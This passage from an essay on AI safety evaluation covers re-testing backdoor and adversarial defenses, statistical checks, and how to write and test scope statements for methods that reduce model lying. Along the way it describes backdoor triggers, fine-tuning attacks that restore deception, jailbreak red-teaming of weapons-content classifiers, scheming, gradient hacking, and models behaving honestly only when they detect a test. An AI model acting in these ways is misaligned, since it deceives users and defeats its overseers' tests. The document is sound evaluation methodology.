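The evidence needed to answer the third question is often missing. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense against adversarial examples, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier defenses.

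Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed how 183 papers published since 2018 had tested defenses in the neighboring field of backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone tampers with a model during training so that it misbehaves whenever an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture.

Designers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense in only about 58% of cases. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Most papers reported testing one to five attacks. The five most popular attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, so many designers were still using attacks that were several years old.

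The datasets were narrow too. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. (The survey's conclusion says that the 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its introduction doesn't, and most papers used three datasets.)

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defenses in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift stopped nearly all the attacks while keeping the model's ordinary accuracy high. The others failed to stop the backdoor, ruined the model's accuracy or did not finish running.

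Abad and colleagues warn that defenses may be overfitted to the usual datasets, models and attacks. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, but ImageNet's large photographs are a big departure for a defense developed on small pictures. Abad and colleagues also left every defense at its default settings, and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. A defense that needs new settings for large photographs could still be sound on small ones.

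Another of their results is harder to explain as a scope limit. On CIFAR-100, which has small images like those in CIFAR-10, one defense let through 93.8% of attacks by BadNets, a simple method from 2017 that most designers use in their own tests. Even this result might be due to the default settings.

### Experiments that find the cause

If a method fails a new test within its claimed scope, its earlier scores were misleading. The original tests may have been too weak, or the method may have overfit to them. Several experiments help distinguish these causes from each other and from the case where the method is sound but narrow. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a defense that scored well in its original tests.

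| Experiment | The original tests were weak | The method adapted to its tests | The method is sound but narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack far outside the claim | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| The original attack, better optimized | Score often falls | Little change | Little change |
| A new attack of equal strength, inside the claim | Score usually falls | Score falls | Little change |
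| The original attack on an undefended model | May not work there either | Works | Works |
| A new attack with a gradually increasing budget | Score falls well inside the limit | Score falls well inside the limit | Score holds up to the limit |

To check whether an attack was optimized well enough, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling its number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original run was too short. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness levels, white-box attacks usually need no more than 100 or 1,000 steps, but researchers have found cases that needed a million. Starting from at least ten random points also helps.

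A large drop in the score suggests that the original test was weak, as it was for the diverse ensemble of 2020. If the score doesn't drop, the defense may be robust, it may have adapted to this attack, or the attack may be of the wrong kind. Running Sabre's original attack for longer would not have corrected the faulty line in its code.

An evaluator can test for overfitting with a new attack that is as strong as the old one. A stronger attack lowers the score of almost any defense, so a drop may reflect the attack's strength more than overfitting. To compare their strength, the evaluator can run both attacks on an undefended model and on defenses that others have already broken. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same check for any new attack, because it's easy to design one that never works.

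Suppose the old and new attacks both fool an undefended model 95% of the time and a broken defense 80% of the time. If the old attack fools the defense under test 20% of the time and the new one 70%, the difference must come from how each attack interacts with that defense. The new attack also has to be different in kind from the old one. For example, the Basic Iterative Method differs from PGD mainly in lacking its random first step, so trying both adds little.

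Even this experiment can't always distinguish adaptation from a weak original test. A defense may block the old attack because its designers revised the defense until that attack failed, or because its first version happened to hide the gradient. Both would produce the same results, and only a record of the earlier versions would show which happened.

If an attack also fails without the defense, its failure is not evidence about the defense. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing all the protective parts of a system and attacking what is left or, for a defense that relies on random numbers, fixing those numbers. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the attack. If it works, the evaluator has ruled out a general fault in the attack, but not one that appears only when the defense is present.

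Chen and colleagues made a similar check, using a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A higher score would have left too little room for improvement, and a lower one might have meant the model lacked some ability the test required.

For images, the evaluator can increase the perturbation budget in small steps and plot the accuracy at each. A sound defense should stay accurate up to its stated limit, while one overfitted to its tests should fail earlier. This works only with an attack the designers didn't use, because an overfitted defense can produce a curve that looks normal under the original attack.

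The far end of the curve, where the changes to the image are largest, also tests the attack. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If a defense appears to resist changes larger than 9 on most digits, the test is flawed.

Many curves will be ambiguous, since a sound defense can also get gradually worse as the budget grows. Abad and colleagues also found that when they repeated one experiment ten times, the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses, so a single failed run near the limit is weak evidence.

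If researchers have kept earlier versions of a method, they can compare each version's development score with its score on fresh tests. The method may be adapting to its development tests if that score keeps rising while the fresh score stalls or gets worse. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for deception using Petri ratings, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard had improved its development score but got a rating of 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. A method a tenth of the way up got 7.0 and one in the middle got 5.4, but the winner got a slightly worse 5.7.

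This pattern could come from overfitting or from the limits of small models. Chen and colleagues add that the benefit might still be growing, but too slowly for four methods to show it.

### Computing and arguing about what is in scope

These experiments depend on everyone agreeing which tests are inside the claim. For images, anyone who has the original picture and the altered one can check this by subtracting one from the other and comparing the largest difference with the budget. People who disagree about other things will still get the same number, because the check is simple arithmetic.

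Some limits on other attacks are nearly as easy to check. A provider can count queries, and an evaluator can confirm that a prompt injection changed only the data, not the developer's prompt. Deciding whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful takes more judgment.

It is debatable whether two benchmarks test the same mechanism. Before using each benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from it to confirm that it brought out the intended behavior and that the model hadn't misunderstood the task. This check gives good evidence that a benchmark measures lying, for instance, but much weaker evidence that the lying in two benchmarks has the same cause.

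The difference also affects how novel a test can be. With images, an evaluator can replace the whole search algorithm and still keep every altered picture inside the perturbation budget, so the new attack is indisputably in scope however much it differs from the old ones.

A test of deception doesn't allow this. To make a fresh test, the evaluator changes the scenario, the subject or the format, and each change lets the method's designers argue that the mechanism has changed too. An overfitted method may pass a test that is close enough to be clearly in scope, but the designers can dispute whether a test different enough to catch overfitting was in scope. Using several fresh tests that each differ in a different way reduces this problem, because the designers would need a separate excuse for each failure.

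Refuting the two kinds of claim also takes different amounts of evidence. One new successful attack within the budget can be enough to disprove a claim about robust accuracy, but a benchmark score is an average over a sample of questions. If a model's true score is 70%, a test with 200 questions will usually give a result within about 6 points of that, and a test with 25 questions, the fewest that Chen and colleagues accept, within about 18. If a method scores 5 points lower on a fresh benchmark of either size, the drop may be due to chance.

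## Writing and testing a scope statement for an AI safety method

In a scope statement, the developers of a safety method declare where they do and don't expect it to work. They write the statement before testing because new tests can settle an argument about scope only if someone has already written the scope down.

### From a threat model to six entries

Many safety methods deal with models that misbehave without anyone attacking them, so the three parts of a threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) have to become questions about the method and its use.

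| Part of the threat model | Entry in the scope statement | What the developers should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Behavior and mechanism | What should the model stop doing, and what triggers it? |
| Capabilities | Models and sizes | Which model families, and how large? |
| Capabilities | Settings | Single questions, long conversations or agents with tools? Which languages? |
| Capabilities | Later training | What further training should the effect survive? |
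| Knowledge and capabilities | Optimization pressure | How hard may someone search for failures, and what do they know about the method? |
| Limits on all three | Expected exclusions | Where will the method do nothing, or do harm? |

A recent method against lying shows why each entry matters. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to give the same answer under pressure as to a neutral question. A simple version, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to repeat its neutral answer and reasoning under pressure. Their full method, PACT, adds a passage to the reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides to ignore it, and also trains the model on harmless instructions so that it keeps following them. PACT cut the rate of deceptive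 answers from 66.6% to 1.0% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on R1.

**Behavior and mechanism.** "Deception" is too broad for this entry. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as lying if it contradicts its own belief to make someone accept the false statement. It defines the model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure, and it excludes lies of omission. The trigger also matters: *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that models that readily deceive on instruction don't necessarily do so when they have only an incentive.

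Researchers also draw the boundaries differently. Tang and Khanna separate misleading a user who doesn't know the facts from writing false content that the user asked for. On QwQ, counterfactual distillation lowered the rate of the first from 44.1% to 20.9% and the rate of the second from 80.5% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues group the two as one mechanism in their study of automated researchers. Either choice is defensible, but the scope statement has to specify one.

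**Models and sizes.** A scope statement should name the models tested as well as their size range, because a method can work on one model and fail on another of the same size. One of the rival methods that Tang and Khanna tested cut deceptive answers on QwQ to 0.3%, but at the same setting it made R1, a model of the same size, write fluent text that didn't answer the questions.

**Settings.** After counterfactual distillation, R1 gave in to a user in 10.2% of conversations with three turns of pressure, compared with 2.5% of single-turn tests. In an insider trading simulation, several of the trained models made fewer illegal trades, but none became less likely to conceal the ones they made.

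A claim that the effect "survives fine-tuning" could be true or false depending on the data used in later training. After counterfactual distillation on QwQ, 100 more training steps on honest answers raised the rate of flagged answers from 1.1% to 2.2%, while ten steps on deceptive answers raised it to 65.2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

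**Optimization pressure.** Tang and Khanna also trained a hardened version against a simulation of the ten-step attack. The real attack then raised the rate on QwQ to only 4.0%, but tripling the attack's learning rate raised it to 72.9%. They conclude that hardening protects against attacks close to the simulated one. A scope statement that mentioned only "fine-tuning attacks" would omit this limit.

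**Expected exclusions.** Developers should separate cases where they expect no benefit from cases where the method might do harm. For example, QwQ kept 27 of 30 secrets that it had legitimate reasons to keep before counterfactual distillation, but only 2 afterward. A method can also make a different safety problem worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to answer related questions consistently, on 108 models deliberately trained to have faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, so a developer could truthfully claim to reduce reward hacking and still release a more sycophantic model.

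### How precisely recent papers declare their scope

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, has one of the more precise scope statements. It describes filters that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it limits its claim to universal jailbreaks, defined as strategies that work on most of the target questions in a field. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist items as an unprotected model's answer. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that got comparably detailed answers to all eight.

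This claim still leaves a gap, because an attack that got answers to six of the eight questions would be universal by their definition without contradicting the headline result. They separately count attacks that get more than five answers as high-risk vulnerabilities. In a footnote, they disclose that experts outside the testing program found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, after the program had found none. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so a statement about these filters should specify who searched for jailbreaks and with what tools.

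Tang and Khanna precisely specify one threat, an attacker who downloads the model and trains it further, including the number of steps and the learning rate. They are less precise about what they removed. In the abstract, they report that "deception" fell from over 50% to under 3%, but in an appendix they explain that these are mainly the rates at which the model agrees with a user's mistake when instructed to in the system prompt. Such items made up 108 of the 120 test questions for R1 and 270 of the 286 for QwQ.

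Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. They should be better at this because they start from an explicit claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from the claim that an assistant with safeguards doesn't pose more than a set level of expected large-scale harm. It also measures optimization pressure by plotting how many harmful requests each tester fulfills against the time they spend evading the safeguards.

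An explicit claim can still be broader than its evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model can't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. The claim in the main diagram is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The abstract also uses the weaker wording "almost certainly incapable" instead of the diagram's "could not". The evidence covers only specific models and a loosely defined internal deployment. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader claim deliberately because it assumed its oversight would also prevent harm that didn't involve scheming.

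Conference checklists require little precision about scope. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses its checklist to ask whether a paper's main claims accurately reflect its scope. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) answers "Yes" and justifies the answer by repeating the question. The UK's AI Security Institute asks for more. Its five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse begins with developers stating the requirements their safeguards should meet.

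### A statement for a method that reduces lying under pressure

The following statement is for an invented method. Its claim uses headroom closed, Chen and colleagues' measure of progress toward a perfect score.

| Entry | Invented statement |
|---|---|
| Behavior and mechanism | The model tells a user something that contradicts its consistent answer to a neutral question, because its instructions or the user give it a reason to. The reason may be an employer's interest, a reward or the user's insistence. |
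| Claim | The method closes at least 50% of the headroom on any fresh test of this behavior in the settings below. |
| Models and sizes | Chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters from two named families. |
| Settings | English text conversations of one to five turns, without tools. The pressure may come from the system prompt, the user or a document the user supplies. |
| Later training | The claim still holds after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on data without deliberate lies. It doesn't cover training that rewards lying. |
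| Optimization pressure | A tester who knows the method and has the weights searches for 40 hours. No kind of pressure the tester finds within these settings reduces the headroom closed below 30% on 200 new questions. |
| Exclusions, no benefit expected | Lies of omission, false content that the user requests, agents hiding their own actions, and other languages. |
| Exclusions, possible harm | Keeping legitimate secrets and playing a role. |

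The claim covers only what the scope statement mentions. This rule prevents developers from taking credit for cases they haven't tested and lets a buyer see how much remains untested.

The optimization entry sets a lower bar than the main claim because the tester is looking for the method's weakest point. It applies to a kind of pressure rather than a single lie, since one lie in a thousand conversations wouldn't show that the method had failed.

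Evaluators could build some of the tests from MASK. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six prompt types. Developers might work with the prompts about well-known facts and those that test whether the model stands by an earlier falsehood. Evaluators could withhold the prompts about facts given in the system prompt and those about fabricated statistics. The claim doesn't cover the other two types, continuing a false draft and writing disinformation, because in both the user asks for the false content.

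### The same far result with two verdicts

Suppose the developers test two versions of this method. The figures here are invented. Each test has 200 items, and the untrained model answers half of them honestly. In the far holdout, an agent has made a mistake and can hide it from its user, a situation the scope statement excludes.

| Test | Version 1: honest answers | Version 1: headroom closed | Version 2: honest answers | Version 2: headroom closed |
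|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 180 | 80% ± 9 | 180 | 80% ± 9 |
| Fresh, inside the scope | 170 | 70% ± 11 | 115 | 15% ± 18 |
| Far holdout | 105 | 5% ± 19 | 105 | 5% ± 19 |

Both versions get the same results on the far holdout. Version 1 passes the fresh test, so its failure there is a scope limit. Version 2 falls well short of the promised 50% inside its scope, so its claim is false regardless of the far result. Someone who saw only the development and far scores couldn't tell the two versions apart.

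Chance variation would keep the result within the margins about 95% of the time. If a model is honest on a share p of n independent items, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. In Version 1's fresh test, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for the trained model's 85% and 3.5 points for the untrained model's 50%.

Headroom closed is 1 minus the ratio of the trained model's failure rate to the untrained model's, here 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The errors are about 17% of the trained model's failure rate and 7% of the untrained model's. Together, these give an error of about 18% in the ratio of 0.30, or 5.5 points. Doubling this gives a margin of about 11 points.

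The same method shows which gaps between tests could be due to chance:

| Comparison | Gap | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Development (80%) and Version 1's fresh test (70%) | 10 points | Up to about 14 |
| Development (80%) and Version 2's fresh test (15%) | 65 points | Up to about 20 |
| Version 1's fresh test (70%) and far holdout (5%) | 65 points | Up to about 22 |
| Version 2's fresh test (15%) and far holdout (5%) | 10 points | Up to about 26 |

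Version 1 may not have lost anything on the fresh test. For a 10-point drop from 80% to be hard to explain by chance, each test would need about 385 items, and the untrained model would have to be tested on the same number. Version 2's 15% is compatible with no effect.

These calculations treat the errors of the trained and untrained models as independent. Running both models on the same items usually makes the true margin smaller, but it grows if the items resemble one another. When Chen and colleagues checked that each benchmark had enough items, they counted the underlying scenarios in a template-generated set rather than its reworded copies. If the 200 items were five rewordings each of 40 scenarios, chance could explain a gap of up to about 31 points in the first comparison. Sampling error also doesn't include the upward bias from choosing the best of many versions by its development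 score.

### The order of testing

The order of the work determines what each result can show:

1. Freeze the statement and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
2. Develop the method using only the development tests.
3. Run the near holdouts, the withheld tests inside the scope. Some should use new kinds of pressure as well as new questions.
4. Run one final adaptive test, also inside the scope.
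5. Run the far holdouts to map where the method stops working.

Developers rarely know at the start how well a method will work. They can narrow the scope statement during development if they keep the older version on record and nobody has run a holdout yet. Once someone has run a holdout, a narrower claim needs new holdouts.

Chen and colleagues' system froze each agent's paper before training and rejected any paper that didn't match the agent's code. Requiring a section on scope would be a small addition to this process.

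The near holdouts come before the adaptive test because they take less work, and there is little point in spending 40 hours attacking a method that fails on ordinary new questions. For the adaptive test, someone outside the team studies the training procedure and looks for cases it doesn't cover. In PACT, for example, the added reasoning refers to the system prompt or the user's suggested answer. A tester could put the pressure somewhere else, such as in a document the user pastes into the conversation.

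If the method fails at either stage, the developers should report the failure before they revise anything. The revised method then needs new near holdouts and a new adaptive test.

Developers test the far holdouts last because seeing the results can tempt them to change the method or the claim. Success on the far holdouts doesn't widen the original claim. If Version 1 had done well on agents hiding mistakes, its developers could have written a new statement that included those agents and tested it on new scenarios.

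### Using a holdout more than once

A holdout becomes a development test once it has guided changes to a method. If it has only helped developers choose between finished methods, it is a validation set, as Chen and colleagues called theirs, and the final test still has to use a separate holdout. In either case, developers should report how many times they ran each holdout.

A private set of questions stays useful longer if few people get scores on it. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of MASK's 1,500 examples private. A model that does much better on the public examples than on the private ones has probably adapted to the public ones.

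An evaluator who can't create a new test for every attempt can tell the developers only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Under the invented statement, a method that truly closes 50% of the headroom would score above about 62% on 200 items 5% of the time, so 62% is a reasonable pass mark for a single attempt. If the evaluator allows five attempts, raising the mark to about 66% reduces the chance of a lucky pass to 1% per attempt, or at most 5% overall. This calculation holds only if the developers don't see the scores or the questions, since they learn little from a series of fails alone.

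### Failures without an outside attacker

The comparison with adversarial defenses seems to hold even where nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for studying robustness: to defend against a real attacker, to find out how badly a system could behave in an unpredictable world, and to measure progress toward human abilities. They ask for a threat model in all three cases.

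The failure rate that matters is different for attackers and ordinary users. An attacker can keep looking for one prompt that works, while ordinary users encounter an average rate that depends on what they do. As an invented example, suppose a model lies 2% of the time when a user insists on a mistake and 20% of the time when lying would benefit the company deploying it. The overall rate is 3.8% if one in ten of these conversations is of the second kind, and 11% if half are. A scope statement should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of pressure, so that a company can calculate the overall rate for its own mix of conversations.

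The threat can also come from the model itself. *SIGMA* (2026), a method that generates training scenarios, combines 12 domains with three threat models. In one of these, a misaligned model must choose between behaving well and either protecting its own goals or avoiding oversight. The model is then the attacker, and the attacker's knowledge includes anything it can infer about whether it is being tested. A model that behaves honestly only when it detects a test could score well on every holdout. The invented scope statement doesn't cover this case, and covering it would require tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

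### Harms that the author did not think of

A company may need a safety method to cover more than any developer has claimed. It can list the situations its product will encounter and mark each as covered, excluded or not mentioned in the method's scope statement, but it may overlook the same harms as the developer.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls the difference between the people a threat model describes and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap". One of his older examples is cryptography, where researchers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines traced nearly all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Another is drug testing. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of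 most early drug trials, so researchers collected data on doses and side effects mainly from men. In both cases, the tests could be sound within their scope and still miss serious problems outside it.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench. In English, none of the 75 produced an unsafe response. Machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%. Another model labelled the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. His statistical test treats the 375 translations as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests.

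The experiment supports including languages in a scope statement. It is weaker evidence for Gaikwad's larger argument that automated testing can't discover a category of harm that its designers left out. The requests were already on HarmBench's list, so the experiment found only known kinds of harm in new languages.

He recommends that every benchmark declare the languages, jurisdictions and uses it leaves out, and that developers fund evaluators from outside their own circles. Outside evaluators matter because authors can list only the exclusions they think of. Someone who knows the intended users should therefore review a scope statement before the developers freeze it.

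### Scopes written by automated researchers

Freezing the statement prevents an automated researcher from redrawing its scope after seeing a result. But an agent that can see the scores of many earlier attempts, as Chen and colleagues' agents could, may already know where a family of methods works. It could then freeze a scope that covers only those cases before running its own test.

The evaluators can prevent this by setting a minimum scope for the whole project, as Chen and colleagues did when they chose the behavior and the benchmarks. Agents could still predict exclusions, and the evaluators could check those predictions, but every test would count toward the score.

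In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a problem that a fixed scope doesn't solve. Researchers can't safely deploy an advanced AI where it could cause serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the system. Even a scope statement that makes a claim about a proxy precise can't show that the proxy measures what people care about.

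Errors in different papers can also be related, because AI agents share weights and training data, their reviewers share biases, and their papers share methods. For example, if ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

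Several papers' conclusions can depend on the same exclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. If many papers treat gradient hacking as out of scope and a new model learns to do it, their conclusions fail together. Each paper's claim may still be true within its stated scope, but a safety assessment that counted the papers as independent evidence would be badly overconfident.

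Scope statements make some of these shared assumptions easier to find. If ten statements exclude the same case, an assessor knows that the ten results don't provide ten independent reasons for confidence about it. But this works only for assumptions that the authors recognized and wrote down. Bowkis and colleagues warn that other assumptions will remain unknown, and that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two appear related.
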